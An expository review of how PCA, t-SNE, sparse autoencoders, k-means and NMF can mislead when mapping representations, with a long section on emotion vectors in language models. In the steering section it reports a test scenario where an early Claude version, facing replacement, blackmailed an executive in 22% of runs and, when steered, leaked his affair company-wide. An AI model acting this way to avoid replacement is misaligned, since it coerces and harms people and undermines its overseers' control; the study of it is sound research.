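The first two principal components of the random walk explain 76% of its variance, although every step goes in a new direction. A high explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a path is simple. This matters for plots of network training, which researchers make by running PCA on weights recorded at intervals. Earlier work had found that the first two components explain most of the variance in such paths. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the training paths of two image classifiers with their theory and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. In such a walk, the first component captures the drift and the rest behave like the components of a walk without drift.

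### Smooth data and shifted data

Data other than random walks can also produce these waves. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed them in the kinds of data that neuroscientists collect. Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) explains that signals that vary smoothly in time or space produce oscillating components even if nothing in them oscillates. PCA finds the few patterns that account for the most variance, and a few slow waves account for much of the variance in smooth signals.

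Small misalignments have a similar effect, which an appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump *z*(*t*), at its own strength *aᵢ*, but neuron *i* is early by a small time τ*ᵢ*. Its response is then approximately

*aᵢz*(*t*) + *aᵢ*τ*ᵢz*′(*t*).

The second term is the slope of the bump, which goes up and then down. PCA can return it as a separate component, although there is only one signal. In recordings from a memory experiment, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. Misalignment is hard to avoid when the neurons come from different recording sessions. Researchers read all the numbers in a language-model activation at the same moment, which avoids this particular problem. But they also study ordered inputs such as years, temperatures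 and token positions, and activations may well change smoothly across these inputs.

Unlike the steps of a random walk, the days of the week form a cycle. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) links principal components to Fourier modes (sine waves of different frequencies) for physical systems on a grid with the same statistics at every position. Similar algebra applies to the average activations for the seven days. If the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are around the week, PCA can return sines and cosines in pairs with equal variance. If similarity also falls with distance, the lowest-frequency pair comes first, and a plot of the first two components is a ring.

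The averages do lie on such a ring in that plane, but it is enough for neighbouring days to be the most similar and for no day to be special. As the results for months in Llama-3.1-8B showed, the ring is not evidence that the network calculates with angles.

### How network studies have answered the warning

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number had its own learned vector. The first three principal components of these vectors formed a helix, with the numbers in order along it. A smooth random path also has waves in its leading components, so the helix could easily have been a phantom oscillation.

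One of the two reasons Kitouni and colleagues gave to trust the components was that the network kept most of its accuracy when they set all but the first few to zero. This shows that the network can work from those few directions, but phantom oscillations might produce the same result. Smooth data have most of their variance in a few components, so keeping those components preserves most of the information, whatever shape they form.

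The more convincing reason is that the components separated even from odd proton numbers. Phantom oscillations come as a series in which slower waves account for more variance, but an even–odd split is the fastest alternation that whole numbers allow, so smoothness can't explain it. The split also matches known physics, since the standard formula for binding energy contains a pairing term that depends on whether the proton and neutron numbers are even or odd.

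The split is not evidence for the helix, though. To test the helix, Kitouni and colleagues fitted one to the vectors and changed its dimensions. Lengthening it shifted the predictions by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in them. They linked these effects to two other terms of the formula. This is better evidence for a helix than the plot is, although they fitted the helix to whichever part of the projection looked most like one.

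In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had to interpret a bend in the training trajectories of small transformers. Each training sequence contained 16 input–output pairs generated by one hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The rules came from a fixed list of between 1 and 32,768 rules, or from an unlimited supply. A model could memorise the list or learn ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule.

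At each checkpoint, Carroll and colleagues collected a model's predictions on 512 sequences into one row of 8,192 numbers, then stacked the rows from all the models and ran PCA. For lists of intermediate length, the trajectories curved towards ridge regression before turning towards the memorised solution. Citing Shinn, as well as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, they noted that a random walk also gives a curved path, so they looked for other evidence.

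They left exact ridge regression and exact memorisation out of the PCA, then calculated where each would fall in the plane. They also made two checks that did not use PCA. First, the error on sequences with new rules fell and then rose, as expected if a model learns a general method and later stops using it. Second, the distance from each model's predictions to those of the two exact solutions showed which solution the model was approximating. These two checks matter more than the plot, because the two components explained only 27.5% of the variance. However, they were possible only because the researchers knew both candidate solutions in advance, which is rarely true for a language model.

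Sine waves can also be real features of a network. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied networks that do modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. They found that individual neurons learn approximate sine waves. They analysed each neuron separately with a Fourier transform, so PCA could not have created the waves.

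### One t-SNE plot, many datasets

Many researchers plot activations with t-SNE, which places points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. It is popular because its plots often show separate clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that these clusters can't be used to infer how well separated the original groups are.

For each point *i*, t-SNE converts the distances *d* to the other points into probabilities of being a neighbour:

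*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−*dᵢⱼ*² / 2σ*ᵢ*²) / Σₖ exp(−*dᵢₖ*² / 2σ*ᵢ*²).

t-SNE chooses *σᵢ* so that each point has roughly a set number of effective neighbours, called the *perplexity*. It then moves the points around the plane until the neighbour probabilities there match those in the original space as closely as it can.

Adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−*C*/2σ*ᵢ*²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same and t-SNE can produce the same plot. For example, if the squared distance is 1 within groups and 100 between them, points in different groups are ten times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 9,900 makes the squared distances 9,901 and 10,000, so points in different groups are now only 0.5% further apart than points in the same group, but t-SNE can't distinguish the two datasets.

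The theorem measures separation with the *silhouette score*, which compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean almost no separation. For any dataset and any fraction ε, there is another dataset with a score ε times as large and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. With two groups of equal size, datasets of every score between 0 and 1 can produce the same plot, and that plot has a score of 1. Bergam and colleagues also built a weakly separated counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the t-SNE plots of the two datasets were very hard to tell apart.

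However, t-SNE can find groups that independent noise in many dimensions hides from other methods, because such noise has nearly the same effect as adding *C* to every squared distance. Adding *C* is like moving each point √(*C*/2) along a new dimension of its own. The weakly separated dataset also keeps every point's neighbours in the same order. The result therefore undermines claims about the size of a gap more than claims that some grouping exists.

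Another theorem casts doubt even on the grouping when all distances are nearly equal, which is common in high-dimensional data. Any two t-SNE plots of the same number of points can come from datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equally spaced points and produced strikingly different plots with changes of at most 1%. These proofs allow the data to have almost as many dimensions as points. A large sample of activations has fewer dimensions, so it may not have an exact counterpart. Bergam and colleagues also cite earlier work that found t-SNE is better at revealing clusters than continuous shapes, which makes it poorly suited to distinguishing between the two.

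### A trained SAE on a circle

The best possible codes for a circle incur a smaller L1 penalty as the number of atoms grows, but a real encoder might not find them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested this by training ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs learned to tile the circle, and in examples with 4, 8 and 24 latents, the larger dictionaries divided it into finer pieces. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

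Adding atoms reduces the loss only slightly. If the penalty weight λ is 0.1, a value Michaud and colleagues used in related tests, the ideal codes have a loss of about 0.127 with four atoms and 0.101 with 24. But a small reduction on a very common concept can lower the overall loss more than a large reduction on a rare one. Michaud and colleagues were mainly concerned that an SAE might use most of its latents on a few common manifolds and miss rarer features.

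They modelled this as the division of a budget of *N* latents. A simple on/off feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. A manifold can keep using more. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵅ⁾, and the loss on a feature with *n* latents falls as *n*⁻ᵝ. A small β means that each extra latent helps only a little but the gains continue for a long time. The total loss is lowest when one more latent would save the same amount on every feature that has any, and this gives

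*nᵢ* ∝ *i*⁻ᵞ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum of *i*⁻ᵞ over all features is finite. The most common features then take up a fixed share of the latents however large *N* becomes, and the number of features the SAE finds grows only as *N* to the power 1/γ. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as large would find five times as many features. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

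It is unclear whether real SAEs have this problem. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause it. When they let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one in each direction, and the SAEs no longer tiled the shape. JumpReLU SAEs behaved similarly.

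The flat boundary of a latent's receptive field probably explains the change. A straight line can cut a narrow arc from a circle, but when the points vary in distance from the centre, the same line takes in a wide arc of the far points and misses the near ones, so the latent can't represent a single narrow range of angles. The hedged prompts showed that weekday activations do vary in this way. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument that tiling does not waste much capacity in practice.

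Their estimate of α is less well supported. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma models, latent frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They took this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own model that exponent equals 1 + α, so α would be negative and the SAEs would be on the safe side.

They also looked for tiling directly by checking for almost parallel atoms, because neighbouring atoms on a finely tiled curve should point in nearly the same direction. The Gemma Scope SAEs had few such atoms. Some atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, about the value for 24 atoms spaced evenly around a circle, but in the SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never activated in over 250 million tokens. An SAE trained on an image model had many more near-parallel atoms, though these could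 be duplicates.

### Planted dictionaries

A circle is a single concept, but a layer of a language model may hold thousands in superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger test that includes correlated features, hierarchies and superposition. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a version with 16,384 features, each a random direction of length 1. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees in which each parent has four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, and siblings never occur together. The other 5,504 belong to no tree. A few features are very common and most are rare. To make an activation, the program selects which features are present, multiplies each one's direction by a random strength, and adds the results to a fixed offset.

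Because the true features are known, two scores can measure how well an SAE has found them. The direction score is the average cosine between atoms and the true directions they are paired with. The activity score measures how closely each latent's activity follows the presence of its best-matching feature. Both scores are 1 for a perfect SAE.

Nobody can compute these scores for a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect tests, many of them from the SAEBench suite. Chanin examined whether three of the tests rank SAEs correctly. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five architectures (standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. For comparison, he added two SAEs with random weights, one SAE with shuffled atoms, and an oracle whose atoms are the first 4,096 true directions and whose codes are the true strengths.

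| Indirect test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier can detect a feature from a few latents | Rank correlation with the direction score of 0.48 to 0.87 when the SAE was large enough to cover at least part of the target |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing latents harms the classifier for one class more than those for related classes | Correlation of −0.03 at the usual setting |
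| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents makes a biased classifier less biased | Perfect oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at the usual setting |

Sparse probing did best, but its accuracy can be too close to the maximum to distinguish between SAEs. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A researcher can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly from latents whose directions are far from the true ones.

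Spurious correlation removal became a worse measure of SAE quality as the test removed more latents. With 500 removed, its correlation with the direction score was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin also found a problem on Gemma-2-2b, a real language model. With 500 latents removed, scores on both removal tests fell as SAEs trained for longer. A high score on either test is therefore a poor reason to trust one SAE's representation of a concept over another's.

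### A wrongly set L0

For many SAEs, the researcher sets L0, the average number of active latents, without knowing how many features are present. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests the effect of this choice on artificial activations with 11 features present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was at least partly wrong, and those for the most common features were especially inaccurate. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were correct.

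A small example shows why a low L0 causes mixing. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have strength 1, and B is present in 30% of the inputs that contain A. The SAE can use only one latent on these inputs. If its atom points along A, it misses B whenever B is present, and the average squared error is 0.30. If the atom is A plus 0.3 times B, the squared error is 0.3² on inputs with A alone and 0.7² on inputs with both, for an average of 0.21. The SAE therefore reconstructs these inputs better with the mixed atom than with the one that matches A.

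How the atoms mix features depends on how the features are correlated. In a smaller experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, the true L0 was 2 and the SAE's was 1.8. The atoms included some of other features' directions, with a plus sign when the features tended to occur together and a minus sign when they tended to exclude one another. On a real model, a researcher could mistake the first kind of atom for a single broad concept and the second for a scale with two opposite ends, though each mixes two separate features.

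### What planted structure leaves open

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. If an SAE fails on data that really are sparse sums of fixed directions, it is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is weaker evidence, because the designer built the data to satisfy the assumption that SAEs depend on. Most recovery tests make the same assumption, including one with 3,200 planted features, but one benchmark uses 48 planted manifolds.

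The choice of data partly decides which method looks best. SynthSAEBench contains no circles, so tiling a circle can't lower an SAE's score. PCA would do well on data built from a few perpendicular Gaussian sources with different variances. Dyer and Kording illustrate how little principal components alone reveal about the structure of data, using a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and a line drawing of a dinosaur that all have the same components.

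SynthSAEBench reproduces several problems that researchers have seen with SAEs on language models, such as good reconstruction with poor latents. That makes it more realistic than a toy model with five features, but activations with a different structure might cause the same problems.

Even within one kind of design, the details of the artificial data can reverse a result. When Chanin varied the artificial model, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and the direction score ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Michaud and colleagues' SAEs tiled a hollow sphere but stopped tiling it when the radius varied. To apply either result to a language model, a researcher would first have to measure the property that made the difference, which is much easier for a radius than for the true number of active features.

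## The same activations analysed by several methods

A researcher can also run several methods on the same real activations and see which findings hold across all of them. Emotion is a well-documented case in language models. The two scales psychologists most often use for it are *valence* (how pleasant a feeling is) and *arousal* (how intense it is).

### Making 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels that emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics per word, about 205,000 in all.

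They then ran the stories through the same model and recorded activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way up. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean of all the emotions. Finally, they found the principal components that explain half of the variance on emotionally neutral text and removed those directions from every vector.

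In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on six models from Google's open Gemma 2 family. At each size (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), there was a base model, trained to predict text, and a version tuned to follow instructions. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of the same size and gave all six models the same text.

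The outcome for each model is a matrix with 171 rows, one per emotion. Both studies ran PCA and k-means on it.

### An axis and ten families

| Model | PC1 share of variance | PC2 share | PC1 and valence, *r* | PC2 and arousal, *r* | Agreement between k-means runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 15% | 0.81 | 0.66 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 32% | 13% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 32% | 13% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
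| Gemma 2 9B, base | 30% | 14% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 29% | 14% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 27% | 13% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 27% | 13% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The correlations compare positions on each component with people's ratings of 45 of the emotions. The first component has joy and contentment towards one end and fear, sadness and anger towards the other. This valence axis appeared in all seven models. PCA did not use the ratings, so the correlations cannot be the result of fitting the components to them.

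It is less clear how much of this axis comes from the network's layers rather than from the words in the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the axis surprising, because they expected a simple embedding model to give a similar result on the stories or even on the emotion words alone. Hollowell tested something similar by rebuilding the vectors from each model's embedding table, which gives each token a fixed list of numbers before any layer runs. These vectors reflect only which words the stories contain, yet their first component correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51. The correlation with arousal was 0.13 to 0.18 and not significant, so the layers seem to add proportionally more to arousal than to valence.

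Even the early valence axis depended on first removing the neutral-text directions. When Hollowell skipped this step for the embedding-table vectors of the 2B and 9B models, the correlation was only 0.03 to 0.07. Valence was presumably present in those vectors too, but the first component captured larger differences unrelated to emotion.

The arousal axis is more sensitive to analysis choices. In the 26-layer 2B model, the two-thirds point falls at layer 17.33, which Hollowell had decided in advance to round to 17. At layer 18, the base model's arousal correlation is 0.66 instead of 0.50, a difference almost as large as the whole apparent gain from the 2B to the 27B base model. In Claude, arousal occupied a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer, so analysing only the second may miss some of it.

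The choice of stories also affects the results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then ran both models on both sets. The valence correlation reached 0.72 to 0.83 at its best layer in all four combinations. The arousal correlation reached 0.41 to 0.45 on the Gemma stories but never exceeded 0.21 on the Apertus stories, whichever model processed them. The weak arousal axis on the Apertus stories is therefore probably due to the stories themselves. Reporting only the best of 31 or 40 layers somewhat inflates all these correlations.

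On one set of stories, the first component in Gemma-4-E4B tracked valence strongly at layer 16 but hardly at all by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed between those layers, as measured by a similarity score that ignores the direction of the axes. Van der Ben and colleagues infer that the representation still contained the valence information. If so, the first component may have stopped tracking valence because another source of variance became larger, moving valence to a later component.

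Although consistent, the valence–arousal plane holds only 40–45% of the variance among the Gemma vectors and 41% among those from Claude. The rest is not necessarily noise. Hollowell computed the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions effectively share the variance, and got values between 6.9 and 8.4. The ratio is 1 if a single direction has all the variance and *k* if *k* directions share it equally. A plane can miss differences such as that between fear and anger, which people rarely confuse but which lie close together on the two scales because both are unpleasant and intense.

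K-means uses all the dimensions, so it can separate such pairs. Sofroniew and colleagues used it to produce ten groups, which were recognisable. One held joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and another anger, hostility and frustration. The researchers concluded that the model has clusters of emotion concepts, arranged by broad factors such as valence and arousal. The arrangement by broad factors is well supported, but the ten groups are weak evidence for clusters because the researchers set that number.

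Hollowell reports two measures of how good the groups are. Their agreement across 20 random seeds was 0.66 to 0.72, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance-level agreement. An emotion's own group contained 71–76% of its ten nearest neighbours. He describes the result as "soft but stable families".

A continuum with no groups can score about as well. Imagine 171 points spaced evenly around a ring, which k-means can cut into ten equal arcs starting anywhere. If two runs differ by a random offset, their agreement averages

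(2/3 − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10) ≈ 0.63,

where 2/3 is the average chance that two points in the same arc in one run are still together in the other, and 1/10 is the chance level. About 82% of each point's ten nearest neighbours would lie in its own arc, since only points near a cut have neighbours on the other side. The emotion vectors do not lie on a simple ring, so this is no model of them, but it shows that scores of this size do not require categories.

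Low agreement between k-means runs does not rule out categories either. Suppose the data had five tight, well-separated groups, but k-means was set to find ten and split each group in half in an unrelated way on every run. The agreement would be only about 0.44. The instability may come from the wrong number of groups, from random starts that end in different local optima, or from a lack of gaps in the data.

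The comparison between models shows that much of the variation in the families comes from k-means itself. The tables of similarities between emotions agreed at above 0.99 for every pair of models Hollowell compared, and he never had to rotate one model's valence–arousal plane by more than 2.2° to line it up with another's. Yet the ten families from different models agreed at only 0.53 to 0.81, roughly as well as two runs on one model. Someone who compared only the families could easily report that tuning or size had reorganised the model's emotions when the vectors had hardly moved.

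### What the averages leave out

PCA and k-means share a deeper problem, because each of the 171 points is an average, and averaging removes the variation that would distinguish clusters from a continuum. Suppose the stories for two emotion words differ along some direction by 0.2 standard deviations. The two sets of stories then overlap by 92%, so nobody could reliably tell which set a story belonged to from its activation. But an average over 1,200 stories has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the two averages are clearly separate, with nothing between them. They would look the same if the stories formed two tight clumps.

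The variance shares in the table also describe differences among averages, so a component that accounts for 30% of the variance among averages may account for a much smaller share of the variance among single stories.

The gaps between groups of emotion words partly reflect which words are on the list. English has many near-synonyms for some feelings and few words for others. A list with several synonyms for anger will produce a cluster around anger, even if the model's representation passes smoothly from anger to fear. Mixed and half-formed feelings are also probably rarer in these stories than in ordinary text, because each story had to make one named emotion apparent.

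Single prompts give some information that the averages lack. Sofroniew and colleagues used templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. In a related prompt, the activation had a larger projection onto the "terrified" vector when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was a safe 1,000 mg, mainly in later layers. The vectors therefore respond to a sentence's meaning and not only to emotional vocabulary. A steady rise with the dose, or a jump near the dangerous level, would describe only that one direction and would not show whether activations in general form clusters.

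The choice of tokens to average also matters. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues made vectors from dialogues in which two speakers have different emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's emotion, but the similarities between emotions were almost the same in both sets. PCA would therefore produce nearly the same map from either set, even though the two maps would lie in different parts of activation space. Van der Ben and colleagues found something comparable across layers, where the best valence direction at one layer often had little in common with the best one at another. A researcher who has found "the valence axis" on such a map may still not know which direction to monitor.

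### Other ways to map emotion

Some studies looked at emotion with other methods but on different text, so the differences between their results do not come from the method alone.

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used SAEs already trained on Gemma and Llama models. For each of 26 emotions, they chose up to ten associated words, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy. All the latents that these words activated made up the model's "emotion space". On a two-dimensional plot, the words for each emotion tended to form clusters, which had diffuse boundaries and overlapped.

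This space is so large that its name may be misleading. In Gemma, it had 8,249 dimensions for English, about half of all the latents in the SAE, although it was derived from no more than about 260 words and the labels themselves. Many of those latents must respond to something other than emotion, such as a word's topic or grammatical form. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose this broad definition, accepting some redundancy for the sake of coverage.

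They next compressed the latent activations of 9,215 English words into three dimensions with CEBRA-Behaviour, a method that can use labels to shape its output, and gave it the emotion labels. The words formed distinct clusters, and each dimension correlated significantly with both valence and arousal. The clusters are weak evidence of categories in the activations, because the method was given those categories. The gradients of valence and arousal within the plot are better evidence, because the labels did not include those scores. However, labels such as "joy" and "fear" already carry a good deal of information about valence, and with thousands of words even a small correlation is statistically significant.

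Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that human raters had labelled by emotion. They prompted Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment, and averaged the activations over the comment's tokens but not across comments. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then mapped the emotions with multidimensional scaling (MDS), which arranges points so that the distances between them match a given table as closely as possible.

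The map was V-shaped, with neutral comments at the bottom, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. It matched human valence and arousal scores better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Choi and Weber interpret this as the V-shaped layout that some psychologists now prefer to the older circle because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense.

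But a single valence scale could also produce a V with neutral at the bottom. PCA turns a smooth one-dimensional path into an arch, and MDS does much the same when distances level off for points that are far apart, as they do here because accuracy cannot exceed 1. Neutral, in the middle of the scale, would then fall at the bottom of the arch, and the second dimension would show distance from neutral, which correlates with arousal in human ratings. The significance test covers the two dimensions jointly, so it can't distinguish a real arousal axis from a bent valence axis. In one dimension, Isomap, a relative of MDS that measures distance along chains of close neighbours, preserved neighbourhoods clearly better than MDS, scoring 0.16 higher in Gemma and 0.13 higher in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the two methods performed almost equally. This pattern fits a curved line, which either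 explanation could produce.

The choice of distance probably also explains why the emotions appeared to need so many dimensions. Choi and Weber obtained a participation ratio of about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B, while Hollowell obtained 7.3 and 7.6 for 171 emotions in the two 9B models. If all 20 emotions were equally far apart, the ratio would be 19, the highest possible. The classifiers' average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer of Gemma, so most distances were close to the maximum and to each other, which pushes the ratio towards 19. Choi and Weber report that their main findings also held with distances based on the angle between average activations, which do not reach a maximum when classification is perfect.

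Their most useful result for the question of gaps is that when a model mistook one emotion for another, the comment's activation lay much closer to the boundary between the two than those of correctly labelled comments did. They had built the map only from correctly labelled comments, which were about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. In Gemma, distance from the boundary predicted errors with 78% accuracy, compared with 69% for always guessing the more common outcome.

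Some comments lie between the emotion groups, and a map made from correct answers alone makes the groups look further apart than they are. Comments near a boundary may express a blend of two emotions, but a comment that contains neither emotion would also lie there, because it gives the classifier no evidence for either one. The result therefore doesn't establish a smooth path from one emotion to the next.

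One can also fit an axis directly to human scores instead of discovering one in the activations. This is the most direct way to locate valence, but it needs the most care. With 45 rated emotions and thousands of dimensions, some direction will normally reproduce any 45 scores exactly, even random ones. A fitted axis is therefore meaningful only if it predicts scores that were not used to fit it. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar problem with a classifier they trained to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of held-out test cases, depending on the type of dialogue (chance is 7%). But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content.

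### Steering with emotion vectors

Steering can show whether a direction affects what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which activity it would prefer in every possible pair from a list of 64, which ranged from formatting data to defrauding elderly people. They used the answers to calculate an Elo score, a kind of rating used for chess players, for each activity. They then added an emotion vector to the activations at the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well the same vector had predicted preferences without steering.

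A second experiment used a test in which Claude, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model attempted blackmail in 22% of runs in this scenario. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more frequent across the test's scenarios, and adding the "calm" vector made it less frequent. Subtracting a large amount of "calm" often led the model to reveal the affair in an email to the whole company instead.

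Each run either contains blackmail or doesn't, so the blackmail rate, an average over runs, can rise smoothly with the strength of the vector even if every run switches abruptly at its own threshold. A gradual rise is therefore not evidence that the model's state changes gradually. The switch from threatening one person to telling everyone does suggest that behaviour can change in kind along a single direction.

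Steering can work with individual emotion vectors, sparse latents or continuous axes, so its success doesn't settle which description of emotion is right either. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with individual emotion vectors, which they had before they ran PCA or k-means. Wu and colleagues shifted the emotional tone of a model's text with vectors built from SAE latents. Choi and Weber did so with directions from their classifiers, and they describe concurrent work by Sun and colleagues, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), in which steering along valence and arousal axes changed how often models refused requests or flattered the user. Because the directions overlap, we should expect steering with one set to work if steering with another does. Evidence for one description over the others would have to come from a case where they predict different outputs.

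### Why NMF notices a rotation

In vision research, *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) compared PCA with standard, sparse and Bayesian NMF. It first tested how well each method recovered the original components of artificial data, made by multiplying two sparse, non-negative matrices and adding a little noise. Bayesian NMF treats the entries of both matrices as unknown quantities that are probably small, and estimates them by repeated random sampling. A sparse decomposition recovered the components best, and only the Bayesian version recovered the sparsity of both matrices, since sparse NMF encourages sparsity in just one. The test favoured the sparse methods because the data had exactly the form that they assume.

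Their next test is more informative about what the methods can detect. They rotated the data, decomposed them again, and undid the rotation on the components. This recovered the original PCA components but not the original NMF components.

The reason for PCA takes one line. If *X* is the data matrix and *R* a rotation, then *RR*ᵀ is the identity, so

(*XR*)(*XR*)ᵀ = *XRR*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ.

The inner products between inputs stay the same, and the PCA codes depend on nothing else. The directions simply turn with the data.

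NMF depends on the axes because it allows no negative values, and the axes determine which values are negative. If the activations of two neurons fill the whole quadrant between the axes, the two parts lie along the axes, at 0° and 90°. Rotating the data by 20° makes them span 20° to 110°, and everything beyond 90° has a negative coordinate, which NMF cannot reproduce. The closest allowed part on that side is at 90°. Rotating this part back by 20° puts it at 70° instead of the original 90°.

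This sensitivity is desirable when the axes are meaningful. Marvi and colleagues want it because each axis in their data is a neuron-like unit with its own response preferences, and they suspect that the brain reads out small sets of such units. The axes are arbitrary in the stream of activations between a language model's layers, so NMF's results there would be partly arbitrary too.

### One network compared with three parts of the brain

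Marvi and colleagues applied Bayesian NMF to brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They analysed three visual pathways separately: the ventral stream, associated with recognising objects; the lateral stream, associated with motion and social information; and the dorsal stream, associated with guiding actions. With 20 components, the method explained almost as much variance as PCA. In the ventral stream, it returned components for faces, scenes, bodies, food and text. The face component's response correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings of how prominent faces were in each picture, and the text component's response correlated at 0.44 with the equivalent ratings for text.

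They decomposed the activations of image-recognition networks in the same way and asked which pathway the networks resemble. The answer varied with the measure. These are the results for AlexNet, an early image classifier:

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction of brain responses from network units | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Comparison of similarities between images | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
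| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The measures use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. The dorsal stream scores highest on linear prediction. The second measure calculates how similarly a system responds to each pair of images, then correlates the network's table of similarities with the brain's. On this measure, the ventral stream scores highest, by a factor of about 1.6 or more. Neither of these measures depends much on which way the axes point. On the third measure, developed by Marvi and colleagues, the ventral stream scores more than three times as high as the other two streams, which are near the level of an untrained network.

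Sparse component alignment assigns each image to the component that responds to it most strongly. It records whether each pair of images shares a component, averages the results over 50 runs of NMF, and correlates the network's averages with the brain's. The assignment turns graded responses into categories before the comparison, so in each run an image that activates the face and body components almost equally counts as purely one or the other.

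Marvi and colleagues tested how much of the contrast comes from NMF alone. When they matched the same components one to one and correlated their responses, similarity was modest in all three pathways. When they applied the two standard measures to the components, the pattern changed somewhat but didn't reproduce the third row. The sharp ventral advantage therefore depends heavily on the step that picks a winner. They take the advantage as a sign that the networks and the ventral stream are tuned to similar things. That may be right, but a more cautious reading is that the two agree on which images belong together, while agreement on finer degrees of response is more even across the pathways.

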